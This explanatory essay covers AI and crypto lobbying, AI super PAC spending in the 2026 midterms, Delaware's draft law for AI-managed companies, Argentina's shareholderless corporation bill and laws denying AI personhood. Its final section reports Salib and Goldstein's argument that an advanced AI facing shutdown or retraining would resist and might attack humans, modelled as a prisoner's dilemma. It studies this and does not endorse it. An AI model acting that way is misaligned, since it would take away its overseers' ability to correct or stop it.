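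The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, was the crypto industry's first major federal law. It covers stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers need a regulator's approval and must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of stablecoins they issue. The Senate passed the act by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122.

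Like a permit for sponsors of AI agents, the Act imposes duties in return for legal certainty. Firms that could meet the conditions gained a business that banks and large companies could trust, and some protection from competitors that couldn't afford to comply. Stigler's theory predicts that an established industry would request something close to this.

The industry wanted a second law even more, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (Clarity Act), which would set rules for most of the crypto market. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the act would divide oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving the CFTC most of the control. Critics say the industry prefers the CFTC because it is much smaller and would supervise less closely. Industry executives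 deny this.

The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to move towards debating the bill, short of the 60 votes the motion needed. Opponents included Democrats and a handful of Republicans (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The Senate never voted on final passage (EconoTimes, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, 2026).

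Supporters were still trying to pass the bill in November. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that it closed a loophole for token issuers that Democrats had raised concerns about, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

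The crypto industry gained at least as much from changes in enforcement. Under President Biden, the SEC policed crypto aggressively and sued companies including Coinbase. Under Trump, it dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025. Its new chair, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry. Like the Treasury's exemption for company owners, this change in enforcement did not require a vote in Congress. A later president could reverse it, which helps explain why crypto companies still want a law.

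### How much credit the lobby deserves

The change at the SEC followed a change of president, and Fairshake stayed out of the 2024 presidential race. The industry may still have had some influence, since crypto executives gave to Trump's campaign directly and he promised a crypto conference in July 2024 that he would fire the SEC's chair. But Trump also wanted less regulation of many other industries, and his family had its own crypto business, so he might well have appointed someone like Atkins without any encouragement from donors.

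The GENIUS Act is better evidence of influence on Congress, because Republicans held only 53 Senate seats and needed Democratic votes to reach 60. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it. A Republican president's influence doesn't easily explain their support, and some of them had seen Brown lose his seat. Others may have reasonably thought that stablecoins needed rules, and the act requires issuers to hold safe reserves.

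In the House, 71 Democrats voted for a market-structure bill in May 2024, six months before Brown lost, and 78 voted for the Clarity Act in July 2025. If his defeat had frightened many House Democrats into changing their position, the number would probably have risen by more than seven. The comparison is limited because the bills differed and Fairshake was already rich and well known by May 2024. Its early spending may have won over some of the original 71.

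The defeat of the Clarity Act in September 2026 is harder to explain if the lobby controls Congress through fear. Senators voted seven weeks before an election, when Fairshake still had plenty of money and its reputation from 2024, yet most Democrats opposed the bill. The same lobby had gotten a narrower bill through the same Senate a year earlier, so the content of the bill and the strength of the opposition must have mattered a great deal.

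Campaign money probably made friendly legislators more willing to spend time on crypto and hostile ones more cautious. The money helped most when a bill could attract moderate Democrats or when an agency already wanted to relax its rules. It did not overcome organised opposition to a large bill. White thinks the 2026 results will weaken the lobby further, because its leverage came largely from politicians' fear of it. Brown had shown that an opponent of the industry could survive politically, or at least come back.

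### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry's first large super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) places it among a group of committees modelled on Fairshake that raise large funds to punish their industry's opponents and help its supporters in both parties. The crypto and AI lobbies share some donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have together given Leading the Future $125 million.

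A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger AI safeguards. The AI company Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. But Public First Action has passed more than $24 million to super PACs, and outsiders can't trace the source of that money because the non-profit does not have to name its donors. A restricted gift can also free other donations for campaigning.

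AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to the June primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

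Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could warn other legislators that writing AI laws was politically dangerous, but the $8.1 million it spent had not elected an opponent of such laws. Although Public First's candidate lost, Lasher might still vote for the policy the group wanted.

Both networks paid for very different messages in different districts. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

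A lobby for AI economic rights could use the same method, which would help because only about a tenth of voters support the cause. It could run advertisements about immigration to help elect a legislator, then ask that legislator for a change in company law. But the candidate's opponent could tell voters who paid for the advertisements.

### Whether AI money hurt its candidates

In South Carolina's Senate race, two committees, one of which supports data centre construction, spent $4.8 million backing the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. This was the AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 percentage points.

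Graham lost, but so did other Republicans with much less AI money behind them, according to figures from White and Sataua. Her loss therefore doesn't by itself show that the money did her more harm than good.

| Race | Republican candidate | AI groups' support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers | just over $1 million | Lost |
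| Maine Senate | Susan Collins | $810,000 | Lost |
| Montana 1st district | Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall | $81,000 | Lost |

In Kansas, the Republican lost a seat the party had held, but the AI money was too small to explain much of that. A national swing to the Democrats explains most of the results in this table more easily than a reaction against donors does. The groups also tended to spend more on candidates in difficult races, who were more likely to lose anyway.

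Voters' dislike of data centres could have hurt Graham even if she had received no industry money. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in several important races. Republicans in Congress are on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), so the issue would have hurt many Republicans regardless of who funded them. The donations may have made the attack on Graham easier to remember, but we can't tell how many votes she lost as a result.

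The AI groups' spending suggests they saw a risk. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point and was spending mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

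The safety side did not do consistently better. Public First helped Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseat a Republican in Colorado, and it backed Ricketts in Nebraska. It also spent $857,000 on a Republican in Florida who lost to Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported. In Alabama it spent $960,000 helping a Republican win his primary, but he lost in November. If voters were punishing AI money, they also punished it when it came from groups that wanted stricter rules.

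The midterms give a lobby of beneficiaries reason to doubt premise 6, that lawmakers respond to organised groups. The AI companies had far more money than nominees or token holders are likely to have, but they lost most of the close races they entered, partly because many voters already had opinions about AI and did not need a lobby to organise them. AI is no longer the kind of narrow question on which Olson expected special interests to win.

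### What the AI groups ask for

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports its supporters' argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Neither Stan nor Sataua mentions a demand that AI systems be able to own property, sign contracts or sue. Reporters covering election spending could miss a minor request about company law, but they would probably not miss a campaign for AI personhood.

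The main donors have little reason to start a lobby for AI economic rights, since AI companies already keep what their systems earn. They might support a narrower change that helped customers use AI agents, such as a clear rule on who is bound when an agent agrees to a contract. That would make agents more useful while leaving them as property.

A national law could still affect AI economic rights indirectly. Depending on its wording, it might override state laws that deny legal personhood to AI, or it might stop a state from experimenting with AI-run companies. In the second case, beneficiaries who prefer to work through one friendly state would have reason to oppose the national law, which is the AI companies' main demand. Their best allies might be state officials who want to keep control of company law and have no particular interest in AI.

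*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, one of which is AI companies gaining much more power and influence. Its author, Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. He adds that companies could use their own AI systems to persuade the public, and cites an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that tried to discredit critics.

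Barnett nevertheless considers company influence reversible. He thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and he expects dependence and company influence to make each other worse. The midterms are consistent with his view of company influence, since voters and rival donors were able to resist a well-funded industry, but they provide much less evidence about dependence. A hospital or bank that could not operate without AI agents might defend the companies that supply them, and it would be a more persuasive lobbyist than a super PAC.

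The paper is about restraining AI development and does not discuss beneficiaries or AI property rights, so its reasoning applies to them only in part. AI companies would resist a law that stopped them from building or selling agents, and so would the sponsors and token holders who profit from those agents. But the companies could disagree with the sponsors and token holders about who should own what the agents earn.

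That dispute would probably begin in the states, which write most American company law. AI groups have already put money into state politics. In 2025 Meta set up one super PAC for California and another for state elections elsewhere, with tens of millions of dollars between them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August 2026 super PACs on both sides of the argument over AI regulation were spending heavily on state elections. A state legislative race costs far less than a Senate race, so a sponsor who couldn't afford to influence Ohio's senators might be able to help elect several members of a small state's legislature.

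## Bills to allow AI-run companies and laws against AI personhood

Delaware may soon suit a sponsor looking for a small state with a friendly company law. Officials there have drafted a bill that would let an AI agent manage a company. The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan in July 2026 with John Nay, the founder of the AI firm Norm Ai. In Argentina, President Javier Milei has proposed companies that need no human owner. Some other American states have denied AI legal personhood, but most of their measures would not stop a company like the one Delaware is considering.

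### An AI manager and a human owner

Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new entity called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC would own its own property and could sue and be sued. An AI agent would have to manage it, and a single member, either a human or a Delaware business entity, would own it. During a trial period only Delaware entities could apply, so a woman who wanted an AI agent to run her translation business would first have to set up an ordinary company to own the AIC.

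The agent would have wide powers over the business but hardly any over its own position. It could sign contracts, pay suppliers and decide to send profits to the member, if it kept a signed record of each action. The member could retrain the agent, or dissolve the company at any time and keep what was left after paying creditors. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name. The company's operating agreement would bind the agent, but the agent could not enforce it.

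The proposal would therefore loosen the financial disability without repealing it. The company would own the property, and the profit would go to the member. The draft extends the legal term "person" to cover an AI agent, but only in its role as manager.

Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Delaware's drafters would have courts presume that the agent knew any fact it held or could derive from its training, and that it intended any result a prudent human would have foreseen. For example, if an AIC sold ladders that its own records showed to be faulty, courts would presume that the agent knew about the fault.

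### What the owner would risk

The main attraction for an owner is the liability shield. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who did most of the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield was like that of any limited liability company.

The shield is stronger than this comparison suggests in one respect. Courts sometimes hold owners liable when a company was merely their instrument, and agency law can hold people liable for those who act on their behalf. An AIC's member could defeat both arguments by showing that the company had enough capital at the time. The member would still be liable for using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Other laws could still apply to the member's own conduct, so someone who carelessly put a dangerous model in charge might be liable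 under those.

To have enough capital, an AIC would have to be able to pay its debts as they fell due and have enough money for its line of business. Its assets would have to exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that much in cash. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would set the minimum.

Another clause may undo much of the shield by requiring the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", a duty that creditors can enforce. Suppose a court orders an AIC with $1 million to pay an injured worker $5 million. The company's debts now exceed its assets, so the worker could argue that the member has to make up the difference. The member would reply that this reading makes the shield pointless. The draft doesn't settle the question.

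Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the liability shield seemed too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The criticism is fair if the member can avoid paying the worker's claim. But if creditors can force the member to put more money into the company, the owner of an AIC would have less protection than the owner of an ordinary limited liability company.

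### Getting in, and what the public could see

At first, AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can suspend some rules for the firms they admit. A committee with ten voting members would choose the firms. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would have seats. The Governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary of State would appoint two more members. Together, the Governor and the Secretary of State, whom the Governor appoints, would control seven of the ten seats. The draft reserves no seats for consumers, workers or insurers.

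Applicants could ask the committee to exempt them from any Delaware regulation or licensing requirement, although the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply, and an AIC could not be a bank. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the group behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that it would learn which exemptions firms wanted when they applied. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court.

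During the trial, AICs could deal only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. An AIC would have to tell each counterparty that the test was temporary and that Delaware did not endorse it, and explain how to complain. A cyclist hit by an AIC's delivery robot would get no such warning, because she had never agreed to deal with the company.

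The public would also learn little about how the trial was going. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) points out that many of the records that firms gave to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report but could choose whether to publish interim results.

That report might come too late to help legislators decide whether to extend the law, which would otherwise expire 36 months after enactment. Officials could take up to six months to put the law into effect, and the sandbox would close 30 months after that. The final report would be due up to six months after the last trial ended. If officials took the full six months to start, legislators could have to decide before they saw the report. They would then depend on any interim reports and on what the participating firms told them.

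The expiry date helps opponents, though, because AIC owners would have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas defenders of an ordinary law usually only have to prevent one. But by then the state would have a small group of businesses about to lose their legal form, and they would be much easier to organise than people who might one day have wanted to own an AIC.

### Who proposed it, and who would gain

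The plan began in 2025, when Representative Krista Griffith and Senator Stephanie Hansen backed a resolution asking Delaware's AI Commission to draft a law for a sandbox. Hansen said in Delaware News that it would put Delaware ahead of other states in using AI agents in corporate governance. By the end of that year, Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work out a structure, according to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025).

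Beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth are hard to find in this history. The closest is probably the billionaire Mark Cuban, who posted on X in April 2026 that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project, which had already been under way for months. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan.

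The people who did shape it have other interests. Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of entity would help. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. A trial with fifty AICs would therefore bring in $50,000 a year, and adding 1% to the state's current revenue from companies would take about 20,000 of them. The money would matter only if the AIC became a permanent part of state law, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the trial goes well.

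Norm Ai sells AI systems for legal and compliance work, and it leads the partnership that is preparing the framework for companies that want to take part. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that both authors of the plan would help carry it out, Patibanda-Sanchez as the official in charge and Nay through his company. A firm that helped write the rules would be well placed to sell services to companies that had to follow them. But Nay co-wrote an essay in *Science* in 2023 about AI agents running companies, so he may well believe in the idea regardless of profit.

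Delaware's lawyers and registration firms would have more certain gains. The state's Court of Chancery would hear every dispute over an AIC's approved business, and Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, could expect to advise some of the owners. Each AIC would need a registered agent to receive legal papers, and only firms that already did this for more than 50 entities would qualify. That rule would keep newcomers out of a market that the same law creates, and is the kind of barrier to entry Stigler described.

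The AIC law would give token holders very little. A member could transfer its interest in an AIC only as a whole, so nobody could divide it into tokens and sell them. A parent company could still sell its own shares or tokens, but the law would give their buyers no claim on the agent's business.

This resembles how states dropped the limits on family trusts, where lawyers and bankers wrote the laws before most of the families knew they wanted them. Premise 4, which requires beneficiaries to organise, may therefore be stricter than necessary, because officials and professional firms that expect to serve AI-run companies can start the process themselves.

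### Whether a new company adds someone to sue

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, so it is better to give each one a legal identity that courts can hold responsible. If the United States doesn't offer one, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Callahan similarly told the committee in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that nobody was clearly accountable when things went wrong.

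The argument is strongest for an agent with no identifiable owner. But the creator Fagan describes, who hides his link to an agent to avoid tax and lawsuits, would be unlikely to apply to a committee that included the Attorney General. A victim could already sue most of the firms that would apply. If a haulage firm uses an AI agent to plan its routes and a lorry crashes, the injured driver can sue the firm. If the firm moves the agent into an AIC, she may only be able to sue a much smaller company.

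Sponsors might not gain much either. Nay argued in a 2023 essay that existing law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. A sponsor who agreed would have to decide whether official recognition and a few exemptions were worth the capital requirement, the logs, the audits and the yearly tax. If few firms applied, that would be evidence against premise 3, that loosening the restriction would raise beneficiaries' profits.

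### Splitting a business into a hundred companies

Even a well-designed capital requirement may fail if one owner can have any number of companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this problem in a November 2026 paper, which Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises. He treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when the owners would still have reason to take proper care. His reasoning also applies to AICs, because they have limited liability whether or not the agent running them is a legal person.

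AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. In an invented example, a sponsor has 100 agents that control heating systems in large buildings. Each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 million accident, so together they cause an average of one a year. The sponsor has $10 million of capital and can put it into one company or split it evenly among several.

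| Structure | Paid to victims per accident | Left for victims to bear | Yearly saving to the sponsor if accidents halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $10 million | $2 million | nothing | $1 million |
| 20 companies with $500,000 each | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| 100 companies with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $1.9 million | $50,000 |

If a better monitoring system cost $500,000 a year and halved the number of accidents, it would prevent $1 million of harm a year, so someone should buy it. The sponsor with a single company would buy it, but the sponsors with 20 or 100 companies would not, even though the total capital is $10 million in every case. Zucca makes the same point about groups of agents, finding that even companies with a few units each preserve most of the shield.

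Delaware's draft sets the capital requirement for each company separately and does not limit how many AICs one member may own. The committee could refuse an applicant who was obviously splitting a business among several AICs, and the sponsor would need the committee's approval for each new use of AI. If AICs later left the sandbox and anyone could register one, that check might disappear. A hundred companies would then cost $100,000 a year in tax and, in the example, save the sponsor $1.9 million in compensation. The duty to top up an AIC's capital could prevent much of this, but only if courts interpret it in the victims' favour.

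Zucca is also concerned that many companies may use the same AI model. Normally a large group of firms can share risk because their accidents happen at different times. If a fault in the model made all 100 heating systems fail on the same night, the harm would be $200 million, but the sponsor would still have only $10 million in capital. Victims would bear the remaining $190 million even if the sponsor had combined the companies.

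The model's developer is the firm best able to prevent that night's loss. Zucca argues that under current liability rules the developer pays only a small fraction of the harm its model's defects cause. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. Rules commonly require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk, to discourage it from selling bad loans. A developer that kept 5% of the $190 million unpaid loss would owe $9.5 million. Zucca concludes that it would take enough care only if it bore nearly all of that loss, or the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work.

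Ordinary solvency rules may not help either. Insurance regulators often ask a firm to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. If a shared fault had a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year, a firm could meet that standard without holding any capital against the fault, and would gain almost nothing by making the fault rarer.

Zucca does not think this makes limited liability for AI entities unworkable. He would have courts add together the liabilities of companies under common control and make developers liable for defects, with capital set aside to pay. These conditions would make the arrangement much less attractive to the owners who would gain most from splitting. The conditions would mostly benefit future accident victims, who are in no position to lobby. Lawyers who represent injured people may be the most likely to lobby on their behalf, since neither the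 lawyers nor their clients gain much from suing a company with almost no assets.

### Argentina's company without shareholders

Milei, a libertarian economist, had sent his own bill to Argentina's Congress by early July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders.

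This comes much closer than Delaware's plan to giving AI systems economic rights. An AIC always has a member who can close it and collect what remains. An Argentine corporation with no shareholders would have no human owner. It would formally own its profits, and in principle it could keep them for as long as it lasted and spend them as its agents decided.

Even in the most autonomous version, which keeps its records on a blockchain, a human legal representative would have to act for the corporation whenever the law required a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

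| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill, most autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Human owner | One member, directly or through a company | Optional |
| Who runs it | An AI agent | AI agents |
| Human liability | Limited, with exceptions | Unlimited for the promoter's obligations |
| Stage | Not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Before Congress in July 2026 |

The value of the promoter's liability to an injured person depends on which debts it covers and whether the promoter can pay them. If it covers only obligations from the time of formation, a promoter could face little risk once the corporation is running. If it also covers later accidents, wealthy people would be reluctant to volunteer, and the corporation might pay someone with no savings to take the role. A victim would then have an unlimited claim against a person who couldn't pay, the same problem as with the nominee in Pearson's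 example.

Either way, the bill would create paid roles for promoters and representatives. Like nominees, the people in these roles would have reason to defend the rule that created their jobs. They might support AI-run companies in general but oppose the last step, a corporation that needed no humans.

The bill seems to owe more to Milei's politics than to a lobby of this kind, since promoters and representatives of non-human corporations did not exist when he proposed it. His party was still well short of a majority in both houses after the 2025 elections, so he would need other parties' votes to pass it. The bill comes closest so far to what Harari feared, a corporation with no humans in it that can spend money on politics. Shareholders can tell a company to stop lobbying, but an Argentine corporation without shareholders might have nobody who could do so.

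### Laws that deny AI personhood

American states that oppose AI personhood have mostly written short, general declarations. These can stop an AI system from owning property in its own name without affecting a company that a human owns and an AI agent runs.

| State | What the measure does | Likely effect on a human-owned, AI-run company |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 law | Denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment | None |
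| Utah, 2024 law | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI and a list of other things | None |
| Tennessee, bill | Takes AI out of the legal definition of "person" | Might stop AI from being the formal manager |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Denies AI personhood and property, and bars it from managing companies | Would ban an official AI manager |

Utah's law against AI personhood followed a campaign for legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, and it also denies personhood to plants, weather and bodies of water. AI was not the main concern, and legislators who wanted to stop environmental lawsuits could add it to the list with no AI system or sponsor there to object. The law therefore gives little indication of how Utah would vote if a local industry wanted AI-run companies. Quinn notes that several states have passed laws recognising businesses governed by blockchain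 software. Utah did so before it denied AI personhood.

Tennessee's approach could affect who can manage a company. Company laws often require a manager to be a "person", which can include another company. If the definition excludes AI, an AI agent could not formally hold the post, although a human manager could follow the agent's advice on everything.

Ohio's bill, which the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, is the broadest. It would declare that AI systems are not conscious and deny them "any form of legal personhood" (quoted in Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). News coverage concentrated on a clause that would stop people from marrying AI systems, but the clauses on property and company management matter more here. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, when the session ends.

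A company could get around even Ohio's bill by paying a human director to approve whatever the AI agent proposed. A ban on AI managers would create a new kind of nominee, who lends a company their name as a manager instead of as an owner. Enforcing the ban would require proving that the director never made a real decision, which would be difficult if they read each proposal before approving it.

A company formed in another state could be even harder to stop. American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, including who manages it. If a Delaware AIC opened an office in Ohio, the courts there would have to decide whether Ohio's objection to AI managers outweighed that custom. Ohio could certainly apply its own safety and negligence rules to what the company did in the state.

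### Liability without personhood

Ehrett wrote his report for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life. He objects partly on moral grounds, and worries that AI personhood would make relationships with chatbots respectable. But he puts liability first among the likely consequences, because companies could blame the AI system for harm they now have to answer for themselves.

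He describes an attempt at something similar in court. In 2024 parents sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the suicide of their teenage child, who had been using its service. The company's lawyers argued that the constitution protects speech even when it does not come from a human. The company wanted this protection for itself, not for its chatbot, and in 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The case shows why a beneficiary might use the language of AI rights in a defence that would give the AI system nothing.

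An AI company would probably prefer to keep what its systems earn while someone else pays for the damage they cause. Full personhood would free it from paying for the damage, but the AI system would then own the earnings. Delaware's form of company might let it keep the earnings and still avoid paying. Ehrett's concern about liability is a good reason to examine AICs closely, but a law against personhood would not affect them.

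He proposes treating AI as a tool and applying ordinary product liability law, under which manufacturers pay for harm their defective goods cause. Zucca similarly proposes that developers pay for defects in their models. The two have very different concerns, so a campaign for developer liability could attract both social conservatives and economists who are open to AI companies in principle.

An earlier proposal to make AI a legal person so that it could pay its own debts failed. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. According to Ehrett, technologists reacted strongly against this, and the idea has not returned in later resolutions. Delaware's officials give much the same reason for creating the AIC, but the AIC is a company with an owner, a form that legislators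 already know.

Arguments about what an AI system deserves could matter later. Ehrett compares them with lawsuits in which lawyers asked New York courts to recognise two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as persons. An appeals court refused, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That objection might apply less to an AI agent that could sign a contract and pay damages. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has suggested that a sentient AI might deserve rights like those of people or corporations. But people who agree with Forrest might be awkward allies for sponsors, because an agent with its own rights could refuse to hand over the profits.

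### How diffuse the opposition is

Premise 5 is that the public has little at stake and will not organise. Opposition to Delaware's plan appeared before anyone had introduced the bill. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's part in the plan. He warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

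Comer will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control, and his successor may not pursue the matter. But his letter shows that opposition can come from a single official, not only from voters with 15 cents at stake. An official can easily take up a cause if he expects the public to agree with him. On AI personhood he would have good reason to expect that, because a large majority in the poll Brakel cites wanted AI kept as a tool.

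That poll is weaker evidence about AI-run companies. A voter who thinks of AI as a tool might accept an AIC because a human owns it, or reject it because no human supervises its daily decisions. Supporters of the Delaware plan can truthfully say that the plan does not give AI personhood. If voters accept that, sponsors might get most of what they want without changing anyone's mind about AI rights.

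Opposition to AI economic rights therefore seems broad and already partly organised. The people a weak capital rule would harm are scattered and mostly unaware of it, so a lobby would do better to focus on that rule. It could ask the Secretary of State for a lower minimum or the committee for another exemption, and the public might never see the records.

The bill's new $1,000 tax gives the state a reason to want AICs, but it also means that Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of each house to approve the bill, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. Nine senators could therefore block it. Representative Cyndie Romer, who helped to prepare the plan, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027.

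## Whether AI economic rights would be a reform or a loss of control

A legislator voting on AI-run companies has to judge the proposal as well as the people who would profit from it, because their self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. Irish Protestant landowners expected better rents from Catholic relief, and many American fathers gained from married women's property rights, but both reforms ended injustices. Sponsors and token holders might likewise be asking for a change that would make everyone safer, or for one that no later government could reverse.

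### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that economic rights for AI systems would protect people. They focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its owner wants. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its current goals, so it has good reason to resist.

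Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, humans get 5 by attacking it and 3 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI system. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

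Threatening an AI system with punishment changes little, because a system that expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down is also weak protection, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems become more capable, and they lose roughly as much by granting it as the AI system gains. The two sides also can't simply sign a peace treaty, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue.

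Courts can enforce smaller bargains, though, and each one benefits both parties. An AI system might supply a cancer drug in return for computing power. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who wronged it.

Suppose this trade is worth an extra 0.5 a year to each side, and each values a gain 10% less for every year of delay. The trade is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, which raises the payoff of peace to 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5 but ends the trade, so a side that expects peace now does better by staying peaceful, though a side that expects an attack should still attack. Economic rights therefore make peace possible in this version of the game but don't guarantee it.

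The result also depends on humans having something to sell. With these numbers, trade must be worth more than 0.2 a year to the AI system, or it will again do better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could stay useful even if AI systems surpassed them at everything. A system that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs would make more by paying a person $30 to spend an hour checking a warehouse than by doing the check itself. But if it could do the check on spare computer chips for $5, the person would have to accept less than $5 to get the job.

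Another worry is that AI systems would use their wealth to gain power. An AI system that gets 8 from peace and 5 from a successful attack has reason to keep the peace, but it would lose that reason if its wealth raised the payoff from a successful attack to 10. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, and that if economic rights affect an AI system's behaviour at all, the expected effect is good.

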